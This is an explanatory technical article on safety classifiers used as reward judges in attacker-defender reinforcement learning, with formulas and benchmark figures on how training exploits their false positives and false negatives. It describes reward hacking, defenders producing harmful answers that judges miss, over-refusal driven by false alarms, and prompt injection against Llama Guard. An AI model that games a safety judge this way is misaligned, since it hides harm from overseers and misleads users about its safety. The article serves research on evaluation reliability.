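# How well safety classifiers judge text written by attackers and defenders trained with reinforcement learning

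## What the classifiers learned from, and what training asks them to judge

A safety classifier is a language model that developers have trained further, on labelled examples, to decide whether a piece of text is harmful. It receives a chatbot's answer, usually with the user's request, and returns a short verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with a category of harm. Companies use these classifiers to catch harmful requests and answers passing between a chatbot and the public, and researchers use them to count how often an attack on a chatbot succeeds.

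Safety classifiers have a third use in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model writes text, receives a numerical reward for it, and becomes more likely to write text that earns a high reward. In adversarial safety training, one role, the attacker, learns to write prompts that draw out harmful answers, and the other, the defender, learns to answer safely. A safety classifier decides who won each exchange, because people are too slow and too expensive to judge them all. The text it judges keeps changing as the attacker and defender learn, although its developers fixed its own training text before the two started.

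Researchers call a model in training a policy, and policy text is what it writes at a given point in training. A judge is any automated system that decides whether text is harmful. Safety classifiers are one kind. The other common kind is the prompted judge, a general chat model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, given written instructions to grade answers.

### Two different questions

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists 510 harmful behaviours, such as writing a keylogger (a program that secretly records keystrokes), and introduces a classifier to decide whether a chatbot has performed a given one. The classifier's input contains the behaviour, the chatbot's answer and any context passage the behaviour refers to, but not the attacker's prompt. A clear attempt counts even if the code has errors or the answer includes a warning. Discussing the behaviour without carrying it out does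 not count, and neither does an answer that is harmful in some other way.

Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023) judges conversations against a written policy. Its input has four parts: an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and the required output format. The first word of the output is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word serves as a score. A second line lists any violated categories. Anyone using the model can substitute a different list of categories.

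WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, judges three things at once: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) presents Qwen3Guard partly as a source of reward for reinforcement learning. Qwen3Guard adds a middle grade, "controversial", for text on which reasonable policies differ. Its strict mode counts controversial answers as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe.

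The two kinds of question can give different verdicts on the same text. Suppose the attacker wants a keylogger and the defender produces a racist tirade instead. The attack has failed by HarmBench's rules, but the answer is unsafe under Llama Guard's policy. The HarmBench classifier never receives the attacker's prompt, so strange wording in the prompt cannot directly affect its verdict. Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard do read the prompt, and Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard may be open to prompt injection, meaning text in its input that overrides its instructions.

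### Where the training text and the labels came from

| Classifier | Base model | Training examples | Main source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, first version (2023) | Llama 2 7B | About three-quarters of 13,997 prompts and answers | Meta's in-house red team |
| HarmBench classifier (2024) | Llama 2 13B Chat | Cases of disagreement with GPT-4, from 15 rounds | GPT-4 |
| WildGuard (2024) | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 86,759 prompts and prompt-answer pairs | GPT-4, with a human audit of 500 items |
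| Qwen3Guard (2025) | Qwen3 (0.6B, 4B, 8B) | Over 1.19 million prompts and answers | A vote among Qwen models |

Well-behaved chatbots refuse to write harmful answers, so each team found a different way to get them. Inan and colleagues took the opening prompts from a set of human-written attacks that Anthropic had published, discarded the original replies, and had one internal Llama model write new ones, some cooperative and some not. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, sent each prompt to eight chat models with an added instruction to comply or to refuse. An early prototype of their classifier mislabelled certain kinds of answer, mostly ones that complied but added caveats, so they also had GPT-4 write examples of these. The WildGuard set also includes real users' prompts, but without answers, so all 37,976 answers in it came from nine models. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that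 this finite set of models may not cover every pattern of response. The Qwen Team used base models, which have had no safety training, to write the unsafe answers, and added output from reasoning models, whose visible "thinking" reads very differently from an ordinary reply.

Mazeika and colleagues built their training set in rounds, each time sampling 10,000 to 15,000 answers from a pool of 10 to 20 chat models. Their templates called for compliance, refusal, partial compliance, or a refusal followed by compliance. GPT-4 labelled the answers. The team added the cases where the current classifier disagreed with GPT-4 to the training set, then retrained from the original Llama 2 model. The templates cover a good range of evasive answers, but they are still requests made openly to a chatbot. Answers produced by attacks entered only the validation set of 600 human-labelled examples. The team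 also tuned GPT-4's labelling instructions on those 600 examples, so the examples later used to measure the classifier had already shaped the labels it was trained on.

Only the first Llama Guard was trained entirely on labels written by people. The other three were trained mainly on labels from chat models, and may repeat those models' errors. Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with the majority vote of human annotators on 500 items. The two agreed on 92% of items for prompt harm, 95% for refusal and 82% for answer harm. So the labels are noisiest on answer harm, which is what the attacker and defender compete over. People also find answer harm hard to judge. On WildGuard's test set, agreement among three annotators had a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Qwen Team report that their voting scheme reached an F1 score (a combined measure of the precision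 and recall defined below) above 0.9 on a small human-labelled set.

Llama Guard has several versions, so a result for "Llama Guard" means little without a version number. Rao and colleagues describe version 2 as built on Llama 3, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests versions 3 and 4, which have 8 and 12 billion parameters respectively.

### One step of training

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, give a full account of such a system, in which a single model plays both roles in turn. A step runs like this:

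1. The attacker receives a seed request from a fixed dataset. Some seeds are harmful (a program that deletes government files) and some only resemble harmful ones (a program that reads public government files).
2. After some private reasoning the attacker rewrites the seed. A harmful request becomes a stealthier one with the same aim, and an innocent request becomes one that looks suspicious but remains innocent.
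3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt, reasons in private, and writes an answer.
4. A classifier, for instance WildGuard or Qwen3Guard, reads the prompt and the answer without the private reasoning. It returns three yes-or-no verdicts: harmful prompt, harmful answer, refusal.
5. A formula turns the verdicts into rewards. The defender gains a set amount for an answer judged harmless and loses the same amount for one judged harmful. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses it for the reverse. The attacker competes for the opposite outcomes.
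6. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that well-rewarded text becomes more probable in each role.

One smaller term rewards both the attacker and the defender for following the required format, and another rewards the attacker for preserving the seed's intent. Every part of the reward except the format term depends on a classifier's output.

The last step uses a quantity called the advantage. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it is

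A = R − β · Σ log(π / π_ref)

where R is the reward for the whole text, π is the probability that the current model gives to a token, π_ref is the probability that a reference model gives to it, and the sum runs from the current token to the end of the text. The algorithm then rescales the advantages separately for attacker and defender, raises the probability of tokens with a positive value and lowers the others, within a limit on how far one update can go. The subtracted part, known as a KL penalty, makes it costly to drift away from the reference model, and the number β sets how costly. It slows the change in policy text. But the reference is a chat model, and staying close to it is no guarantee of staying close to anything the classifier learned from.

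Wrong verdicts can raise the defender's reward for a harmful answer. Suppose both reward amounts are 1 and the defender complies with a harmful prompt. Correct verdicts give it a reward of -2. If the classifier wrongly labels the answer harmless but correctly labels it a non-refusal, the two terms cancel and the reward is 0. If the classifier also mistakes the answer for a refusal, the defender earns 2, the maximum. Nobody reads the text during the training step, so the update goes ahead as it would after a correct verdict.

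Other designs use two separate models or hold one side fixed, but the classifier has the same role. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of the difficulty. They forbid optimising directly against their main classifier, because training exploits whatever errors a classifier has. They also released a second classifier, built on a different base model with half the training examples, for methods that consult one while searching for attacks.

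### How policy text departs from the training text

Distribution shift is a difference between the text developers used to train and test a classifier and the text it now receives. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of this shift in attack research: the attack, the model under attack, and the subject of the request. All three arise in attacker-defender training, where each update also changes the text again while the classifier stays the same.

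Unusual prompts are the most obvious way that text produced during reinforcement learning can differ from a classifier's training data. Rao and colleagues prepared WildGuard for disguised requests by collecting tricks from real users' conversations and combining two to seven at a time. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning isn't limited to those tricks.

Attacks can also degrade the answer. Schwinn and colleagues point out that adversarial prompts may produce distorted text to which a language model would assign very low probability, unlike the standard harmful answers that judges learn from. An answer can also be nearly empty or off topic. Training sets tend to contain few such examples, sometimes by design. Inan and colleagues, for instance, discarded examples with badly formatted inputs or outputs when they cleaned Llama Guard's data.

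Each model has its own style of refusing, hedging and laying out lists, and a classifier may have learned to rely on those habits. Liu and colleagues trained defenders from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. WildGuard's training answers include some from a Llama 3 model but none from any Qwen model, so the Qwen defenders' family is new to it. Some of Qwen3Guard's labels, by contrast, came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family as the Qwen defender it would be judging. It isn't obvious in advance whether that helps or harms its judgments.

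Half-compliance is probably the hardest of these for a judge, because people disagree about it too. Schwinn and colleagues had human labellers use a five-level scale. Level 1 is an open refusal. Level 2 is an indirect refusal, where the model seems to engage but redirects or leaves out the substance. Level 3 gives some relevant information with heavy caveats or gaps, level 4 is compliance with reservations, and level 5 is full compliance. Levels 3 and above count as harmful, so the verdict and the sign of the reward flip between an evasive answer and an incomplete one. A defender penalised for both harmful answers and needless refusals has an incentive to settle near that boundary. With Qwen3Guard, whoever runs the training also chooses between strict and loose mode, which moves the boundary.

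Subject matter also affects how well classifiers judge text. Subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence, and training sets cover some subjects far more than others. Llama Guard's data, for example, had 4,292 answers on criminal planning, 222 on guns and illegal weapons, and 96 on suicide and self-harm.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is an answer that the judge labels harmful but people do not, and a false negative is the reverse. The counts below are invented and are for 1,000 answers.

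| | People: harmful | People: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 80 | 45 (false positives) |
| Judge: harmless | 20 (false negatives) | 855 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Overall accuracy is much higher, at 93.5%, mostly because so many of the answers were harmless. The attack success rate, the share of attempts whose answers the judge flags as harmful, is 12.5%, while the true rate is 10%.

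If the defender improves until only 20 answers in 1,000 are harmful, and the judge errs at the same rates as before, the judge flags 16 of the 20 harmful answers and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Precision drops to about 25%, and the reported attack success rate is 6.5% when the true figure is 2%. The classifier is no worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones, but training has made harmful answers rarer, so about three of every four rewards that the attacker receives for a "harmful" answer are mistakes.

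AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to judges that give a score as well as a verdict. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. It does not depend on the operator's threshold between safe and unsafe or on how common harmful answers are. This makes it convenient for comparing classifiers, but it also means AUROC would not reflect the fall in precision just described. Developers also report different measures. Mazeika and colleagues give agreement with human labels, Rao and colleagues give F1, and Inan and colleagues give the area under the precision-recall curve, so their headline figures cannot be compared directly.

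During training, a false positive rewards the attacker for a failed attack and penalizes the defender for a safe answer, which pushes the defender towards refusing more. A false negative rewards the defender for a harmful answer.

We therefore need to know a classifier's precision and recall, measured against careful human readers, on the text the attacker and defender write while the classifier is being used to reward them. Results from before 2025 are out of date for this purpose, because they measure how classifiers from 2023 and 2024 performed on the chat models of those years, and both are now several generations behind.

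## Theory: why optimisation finds a classifier's errors

An attacker's reward can come to depend mostly on false alarms in three ways, and fixing one may not fix the others. The defender may improve until so few answers are harmful that most flags are false alarms (prevalence). Training may move the policy towards text that the classifier already gets wrong (selection). Or the policy may begin to write a kind of text that the classifier has never been tested on and gets wrong more often (new regions).

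### Prevalence

The fall in precision in the earlier example of 1,000 answers follows from a general formula. Let ρ be the share of answers that are truly harmful, r the classifier's recall, and f its false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless answers it flags. Out of all answers, a share ρr is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − ρ)f is harmless and flagged anyway. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) writes the resulting precision as

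precision = ρr / (ρr + (1 − ρ)f)

Suppose the classifier flags 97% of harmful answers (r = 0.97) and 15% of harmless ones (f = 0.15). If the attacker succeeds on 40% of attempts early in training, precision is 81%. If the defender improves until only 2% of its answers are harmful, precision falls to 12%, and nearly nine in ten of the attacker's rewards for "harmful" answers are for harmless ones that the classifier wrongly flagged.

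Error rates on adversarial text can be higher than these. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its ensemble of judges flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. Its developers tuned the ensemble to miss as few hazardous answers as possible, which tends to raise the number of false alarms. They warn that error rates may vary with the attack and the target model, so these averages are only a rough guide to any one training run. The last column below uses these averages.

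| Truly harmful answers (ρ) | Precision if r = 0.97, f = 0.15 | Precision if r = 0.836, f = 0.379 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 81% | 60% |
| 10% | 42% | 20% |
| 2% | 12% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 1% |

The formula is easier to use in odds form. The odds that a flag is right are ρ/(1 − ρ) times the likelihood ratio, r/f. This ratio is about 6.5 for the illustrative classifier and about 2.2 for the MLCommons ensemble. At ρ = 0.02, it must be at least 49 for half the flags to be right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about predicting violent re-arrest, gives the requirement at ρ = 0.01 as 99. Better recall hardly helps, since perfect recall would raise the illustrative classifier's precision at ρ = 0.02 only from 11.7% to 12.0%. Reaching 50% would require a false-positive rate below 2%.

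Low precision does not necessarily send training in the wrong direction, however. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning with a yes/no judge that errs at random, with a fixed probability for each kind of output. In this model, the direction of learning depends only on r − f. If the difference is positive, the behaviour the reward was meant to encourage eventually takes over, and if it is negative, the opposite happens. Prevalence affects the speed of learning. With the illustrative values in the paper's equation, an attacker learns at about 80% of the speed it would with a perfect judge when ρ = 0.40, and at about 31% when ρ = 0.02. So if the judge's errors were random, a safer defender would slow the attacker's learning without changing its direction.

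A frozen classifier with a fixed threshold always gives the same text the same label. If a policy happens to generate a text the classifier mislabels, it can generate that text again and get the same reward.

### Selection

The training step described earlier subtracts β · Σ log(π/π_ref) from the reward. Averaged over the policy's own text, the sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model and the reference model. Write π0 for the reference, q for any candidate policy and R(y) for the reward of text y. Training then tries to maximise

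E_q[R] − β · KL(q‖π0), where KL(q‖π0) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/π0(y))

and E_q means the average over text written by q. This problem has an exact solution, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Define

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for R in the objective turns it into

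β log Z − β · KL(q‖π*)

The first term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to work on control theory in the 2000s. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets it as a belief update, with π0 as the prior and the reward as evidence. Training multiplies the odds between two texts by exp(difference in reward/β), so a mistaken verdict counts as evidence just as a correct one does.

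Suppose for now that the policy writes the judged text itself, that 2% of its answers are initially harmful, and that a flagged answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. Training makes every flagged answer more probable by the same factor, so the mix among flagged answers stays at 12% harmful and 88% false alarms. But the share of answers flagged rises from 16.6% to 99.98% at β = 0.1. The attack success rate measured by the judge is now almost 100%, while the true rate has risen from 2% to 12%. The judge's false-positive rate on the new text is close to 1, even though its verdict on any given text has not changed.

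The KL penalty here is much smaller than the gain in reward. Writing only flagged answers produces a divergence of about 1.8 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). At β = 0.1, this reduces the reward by 0.18, compared with a gain of about 0.83.

Graded scores can lower precision further, because training then favours some flagged answers over others. Suppose false positives score 0.99 and true positives 0.90. At β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the odds that a flagged answer is a true positive by 0.41, and precision falls to about 5%. At β = 0.02, the factor is 0.011, and precision falls to about 0.15%. If true positives score higher than false positives, selection raises precision instead.

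| Reward (initial precision 12%) | Precision at β = 0.1 | Precision at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, same verdict each time | 12% | 12% |
| Graded: false positives 0.99, true positives 0.90 | 5% | 0.15% |
| Graded: false positives 0.90, true positives 0.99 | 25% | 92% |
| Yes/no, errors drawn afresh at random | 99.8% | almost 100% |

Every row starts from the same recall and false-positive rate. In the last row, a harmful answer earns 0.97 on average and a harmless answer 0.15, so no harmless text can earn as much as a harmful one, and the policy converges on harmful answers. In the other rows, some harmless texts earn a high reward every time. So we cannot predict the result of training from recall and the false-positive rate measured once at a fixed threshold. We also need to know which answers score highest and whether the judge's errors follow a pattern.

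Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if it is independent of the query and the answer given the true label, and systematic if it depends on them. By that definition, all of a frozen classifier's errors are systematic. Many will still be useless to a policy, because it learns little from a single misjudged paragraph. It can, however, learn to produce a whole style of answer that the classifier misjudges.

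Egashira and colleagues tested this by adding errors to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker also accepted answers that were nearly right, its false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50 of training, and the share of correct answers levelled off below what training with the original checker reached. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy collapsed. The initial false-positive rate predicted these outcomes poorly, and accuracy could collapse even when that rate was very low.

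Random errors did much less damage in most of the studies reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). In one study, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed when the rewards were flipped on 30% of the questions.

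### The attacker writes only the prompt

The calculation above assumes, for simplicity, that the policy writes the text the judge reads. In reality, the attacker writes only the prompt, and the defender writes the answer. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) formulates the game as two linked problems, each with its own KL penalty, in which the attacker optimises over prompts and the defender over answers. For a fixed defender, the attacker's best policy has the same exponential form as before, but a prompt's reward is now an average over the answers the defender might give.

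This averaging weakens selection because the attacker cannot choose a misjudged answer directly, only prompts that tend to produce one. Suppose one prompt leads to a falsely flagged answer 60% of the time, and another leads to a truly harmful, correctly flagged answer 30% of the time. At β = 0.1, the first prompt becomes about 400 times more probable and the second about 20 times, so training favours the frequent false flag over the less frequent real success.

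The defender loses reward for every false alarm, so it has a reason to stop writing whatever triggers one, and a false positive that it can easily avoid shouldn't last long. But the defender responds to the same faulty verdicts as the attacker. If the judge keeps flagging a good explanation of household chemical safety, the defender may stop giving it and refuse instead.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, argue that a defender reduces reward hacking if it keeps adapting, because the attacker then has to keep looking for something new. An attacker facing a fixed defender tends to settle on a few tricks. In an earlier experiment they cite, 54.7% of the attacker's prompts were about stealing and 23.1% about killing. The argument is good for weaknesses in the defender but much weaker for weaknesses in the judge, because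 the judge stays the same throughout and a more varied search may find more of them.

Paulus and colleagues point out that an attacker whose reward is the defender's with the sign reversed can win by making the defender write gibberish, which neither answers the request helpfully nor declines it well. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. They also have the judge compare two answers rather than score one, hoping that relative judgments are harder to exploit. Neither change helps if the judge mistakes a harmless answer for compliance.

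### New regions

Prevalence and selection would both occur even if developers had measured all the classifier's errors in advance. In new regions, r and f themselves change because the text is unlike anything in the test set.

The effect matters even when harmful answers are common. At ρ = 0.40, the illustrative classifier has a precision of 81%. If the false-positive rate f rises from 0.15 to 0.60 on unfamiliar text while recall r stays the same, precision falls to 52%. Recall can also fall. Rad and colleagues note that both rates may drift during training, in which case their equation describes the direction of learning at each moment. Learning reverses when f exceeds r.

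A classifier might go wrong in this way by relying on a shortcut. Suppose that in its training data, numbered steps after a dangerous request nearly always meant compliance, so it learned to treat numbered lists as compliance. The shortcut works until a defender starts giving numbered reasons for refusing, and then f jumps. If the defender learns to put harmful instructions into a short story without a list, r drops.

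Gupta and Joshi describe a measured case outside safety. One judge that graded mathematical answers without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The comparison was between different models, however, and nobody had tracked a single model through training.

The boundary between selection and new regions is practical rather than mathematical. Under the formula for π*, the trained policy can write only text that π0 could already write. But at β = 0.02, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds between two texts by e^50, about 5 × 10^21, so text too rare to turn up in any test sample can become common. If a few thousand answers from the original model would have revealed the error, it makes sense to call the problem selection. If not, the error is in a new region, and the classifier's published error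 rates don't measure it.

### When the mistake favours the defender

False negatives turn the problem round, because they reward the defender. The share of "harmless" verdicts that are wrong is

ρ(1 − r) / (ρ(1 − r) + (1 − ρ)(1 − f))

With the illustrative values, 2.3% of "harmless" verdicts are wrong at ρ = 0.40 and 0.07% at ρ = 0.02. As the defender improves and fewer answers are harmful, its reward therefore becomes more reliable and the attacker's becomes less reliable. But if the attacker is winning and 90% of answers are harmful, 24% of "harmless" verdicts are wrong.

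Selection is more dangerous here, because a missed harmful answer can be very rare at first and still become the usual output. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) works through a simple case. A base model nearly always writes a good answer and writes one of a set of bad answers with a small probability ε. The true reward is 0 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one, but the judge scores the bad answers higher than the good one by a margin γ. The judge's mean squared error on typical outputs is only ε(1 + γ)², so it looks excellent on them.

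If ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the mean squared error is 0.0225, and a person checking 100 of the base model's answers would have a 37% chance of seeing no bad ones. Yet the optimal policy under the KL penalty writes bad answers 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.6% at β = 0.05.

Selection favours a harmful answer that the judge misses over a real refusal only when the margin γ is positive. With a plain yes/no reward for harmlessness, the two get the same reward, so there is no margin. The refusal term that Liu and colleagues use even favours the real refusal, unless the judge also mistakes the harmful answer for a refusal. A margin appears when the judge returns graded scores, or when a separate helpfulness reward is higher for answers that give users what they asked for. Developers often want a helpfulness reward because, without one, a defender can score well by refusing a lot.

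The attacker doesn't correct the judge's false negatives either. It gets no reward when the judge misses a harmful answer, so training steers it towards other prompts, and the defender keeps answering the abandoned ones harmfully. Users will notice and complain if false positives make the defender too cautious, but false negatives leave a harmful model with a good safety score.

### Overoptimisation of reward models

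Researchers first measured this kind of failure on reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can optimise against such a model before the true quality of the answers falls. Human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true quality. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

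The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are fitted constants, and b governs the decline. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more training comparisons also helped. Like stopping training early, the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

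Gao and colleagues' explanation roughly matches the division between selection and new regions. They start from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the "regressional" form, the proxy equals the truth plus independent noise, so optimisation partly selects for high noise. If truth and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. The true score grows more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Similarly, under the yes/no reward above, true harm rose from 2% to 12% while the judge's measured rate was nearly 100%. In the "extremal" form, the policy moves outside the proxy's training data, where the link between proxy and truth is weaker. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason their gold scores fell. Selection alone could also produce a fall if the errors score higher than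 the true cases, as in the graded example, because the noise is then no longer independent of the truth.

Later work found the same curve in other settings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula still fitted well when they measured quality by GPT-4's preferences.

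*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. It derives that the best achievable true gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. Past a certain point, more optimisation cannot raise this gain without more data. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, growth with M closely matched the prediction. Those experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, and the paper leaves human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

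All three studies examine a single policy and general answer quality. A safety classifier judges a narrower property, in text from two opposing policies. A similar rise and fall is reasonable to expect there, but the fitted constants will not apply. Gao and colleagues also excluded deliberate manipulation of the proxy because they thought their models were too weak for it. They advised caution in extrapolating to stronger models, and current models are far stronger than GPT-3.

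### How large the effects are

The size of the prevalence effect follows exactly from ρ, r and f, although ρ has to come from human labels. The size of the selection effect depends on how false and true positives rank among the judge's highest scores, and developers rarely publish that ranking.

In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people graded 400 answers that an automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. The judge's precision was 59% on answers from single attempts and 54% where it had flagged only one of many sampled answers. That drop is much smaller than in the graded example, and with 400 answers a five-point gap could easily be chance. The comparison also mixes the effects of selection and prevalence, since prompts that yield one flag in many tries probably produce fewer harmful answers to begin with. Finally, sampling leaves the model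 unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning can train it to exploit an error over thousands of updates.

There is no formula for new regions. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors the field's largest gap, because existing analysis covers only random errors. Such a theory would have to predict which errors a policy can discover, which depends on what the starting model tends to write, how often it finds the right pattern by chance, and how much reward is available without exploiting errors. Training runs show policies exploiting their judges, but without human labels it is impossible to tell from a run which of the three effects was responsible.

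## Tests on labelled benchmark text, unaltered and altered

Researchers can measure a classifier's recall r and false-positive rate f directly on a benchmark with human labels. They collect answers, ask people which ones are harmful, run the classifier and count the disagreements. They can also alter the answers in a known way without removing the harm, and count how many verdicts change.

### Agreement with people at release

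The HarmBench classifier, which Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, agreed with the majority of human labellers on 93.2% of about 600 validation answers. Agreement was 94.5% for self-contained requests and 90.5% for requests with a context passage. GPT-4, using a grading prompt from earlier research, reached 88.4%, and the first Llama Guard 66.9%. The 93.2% figure is probably slightly too high because the validation answers had also influenced the classifier's training labels.

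Llama Guard scores low partly because it applies a different criterion from HarmBench's. The team paired each behaviour with a harmful answer to some other behaviour, which HarmBench's rules count as a failed attack. Llama Guard labelled 72.8% of these pairs as failed attacks, and the HarmBench classifier labelled 93.4% that way.

The second classifier, which Mazeika and colleagues released for use inside attack methods, agreed with people 88.6% of the time. It shares 26 of the main classifier's 41 errors. (The paper reports 51 errors for the second classifier, which doesn't fit 88.6% of 600.) The team thinks the two are distinct enough for one to check the other. But if a policy trained against the second classifier learned to exploit one of the shared errors, the main classifier would make the same error.

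Inan and colleagues reported a different measure for the first Llama Guard, the area under the precision-recall curve. It was 0.953 for answers in their own test set, a random quarter of the 13,997 labelled items. About 53% of the labelled answers were unsafe, so random scoring would give about 0.53. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.769 on the same test. Llama Guard's results varied more by category, with a score of 0.716 on guns and illegal weapons, where the test set can have held only about 55 answers. The test involved almost no distribution shift, because all its answers came from the same Llama model and the same labellers as the training answers.

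*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reported the first neutral comparison of safety classifiers. Three experts labelled each of 200 pairs of attack prompts and answers, and the test set also included 100 harmless examples chosen because they resembled harmful ones. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, both prompted to act as judges, each agreed with the human majority on more than 90% of the 300 examples. Llama Guard 2 reached 87.7%, the HarmBench classifier 78.3%, the first Llama Guard 72.0%, and a rule-based judge 56.0%.

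The HarmBench classifier's main problem was false positives. It flagged 26.8% of the harmless answers, many of them among the 100 lookalike examples. This is probably because it was trained only on answers to harmful behaviours. It judges whether the chatbot did what the behaviour describes, and a helpful answer to a harmless request does that too. Liu and colleagues' training deliberately includes harmless requests that look suspicious, so a classifier with this weakness would penalise the defender for answering them.

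### A recheck in 2026

Yang Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the human majority on 596 answers from the HarmBench validation set. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. The three prompted judges had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall was 0.648 for Phi-3.5-mini, 0.174 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.059 for Qwen2.5-3B. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company, Veyon Solutions, so others need to replicate its results, and the code is public.

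The prompted judges were small models, and Gao gave them one short grading prompt without tuning it. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 did far better in JailbreakBench. The low recall is therefore a reason to check a small judge with an untuned prompt before relying on it, but it is little evidence of how well a strong judge can do.

The classifier was 90.1% accurate overall in this recheck. It made about 59 errors, compared with the 41 that Mazeika and colleagues counted. Gao ran a compressed version of the classifier, but its verdicts matched the stored original verdicts on 98.7% of items, so compression can account for at most about eight of the extra errors. The paper does not discuss the rest.

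A precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974 on this set imply a false-positive rate of about 16%, close to the illustrative classifier in the theory above (r = 0.97, f = 0.15). These rates can differ on other text, so putting them into the prevalence formula can give badly wrong results. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight judges with human labels on 1,040 answers from Llama-2 and Llama-3 models under attack by GCG, a method that automatically searches for a string of tokens to add to a prompt. People judged only 48 of the answers harmful. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of these and wrongly flagged 6 others.

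The table below shows the same classifier's results on four sets of answers. Some rates are calculated from the published figures. The balanced subset comes from a study of style changes described below.

| Labelled set | Answers | Truly harmful | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench validation set | 596 | 45% | 97% | 16% | 83% |
| JailbreakBench, all examples | 300 | 37% | 87% | 27% | 65% |
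| JailbreakBench, balanced subset | 100 | 50% | 88% | 22% | 80% |
| GCG attacks on two Llama models | 1,040 | 4.6% | 56% | 0.6% | 82% |

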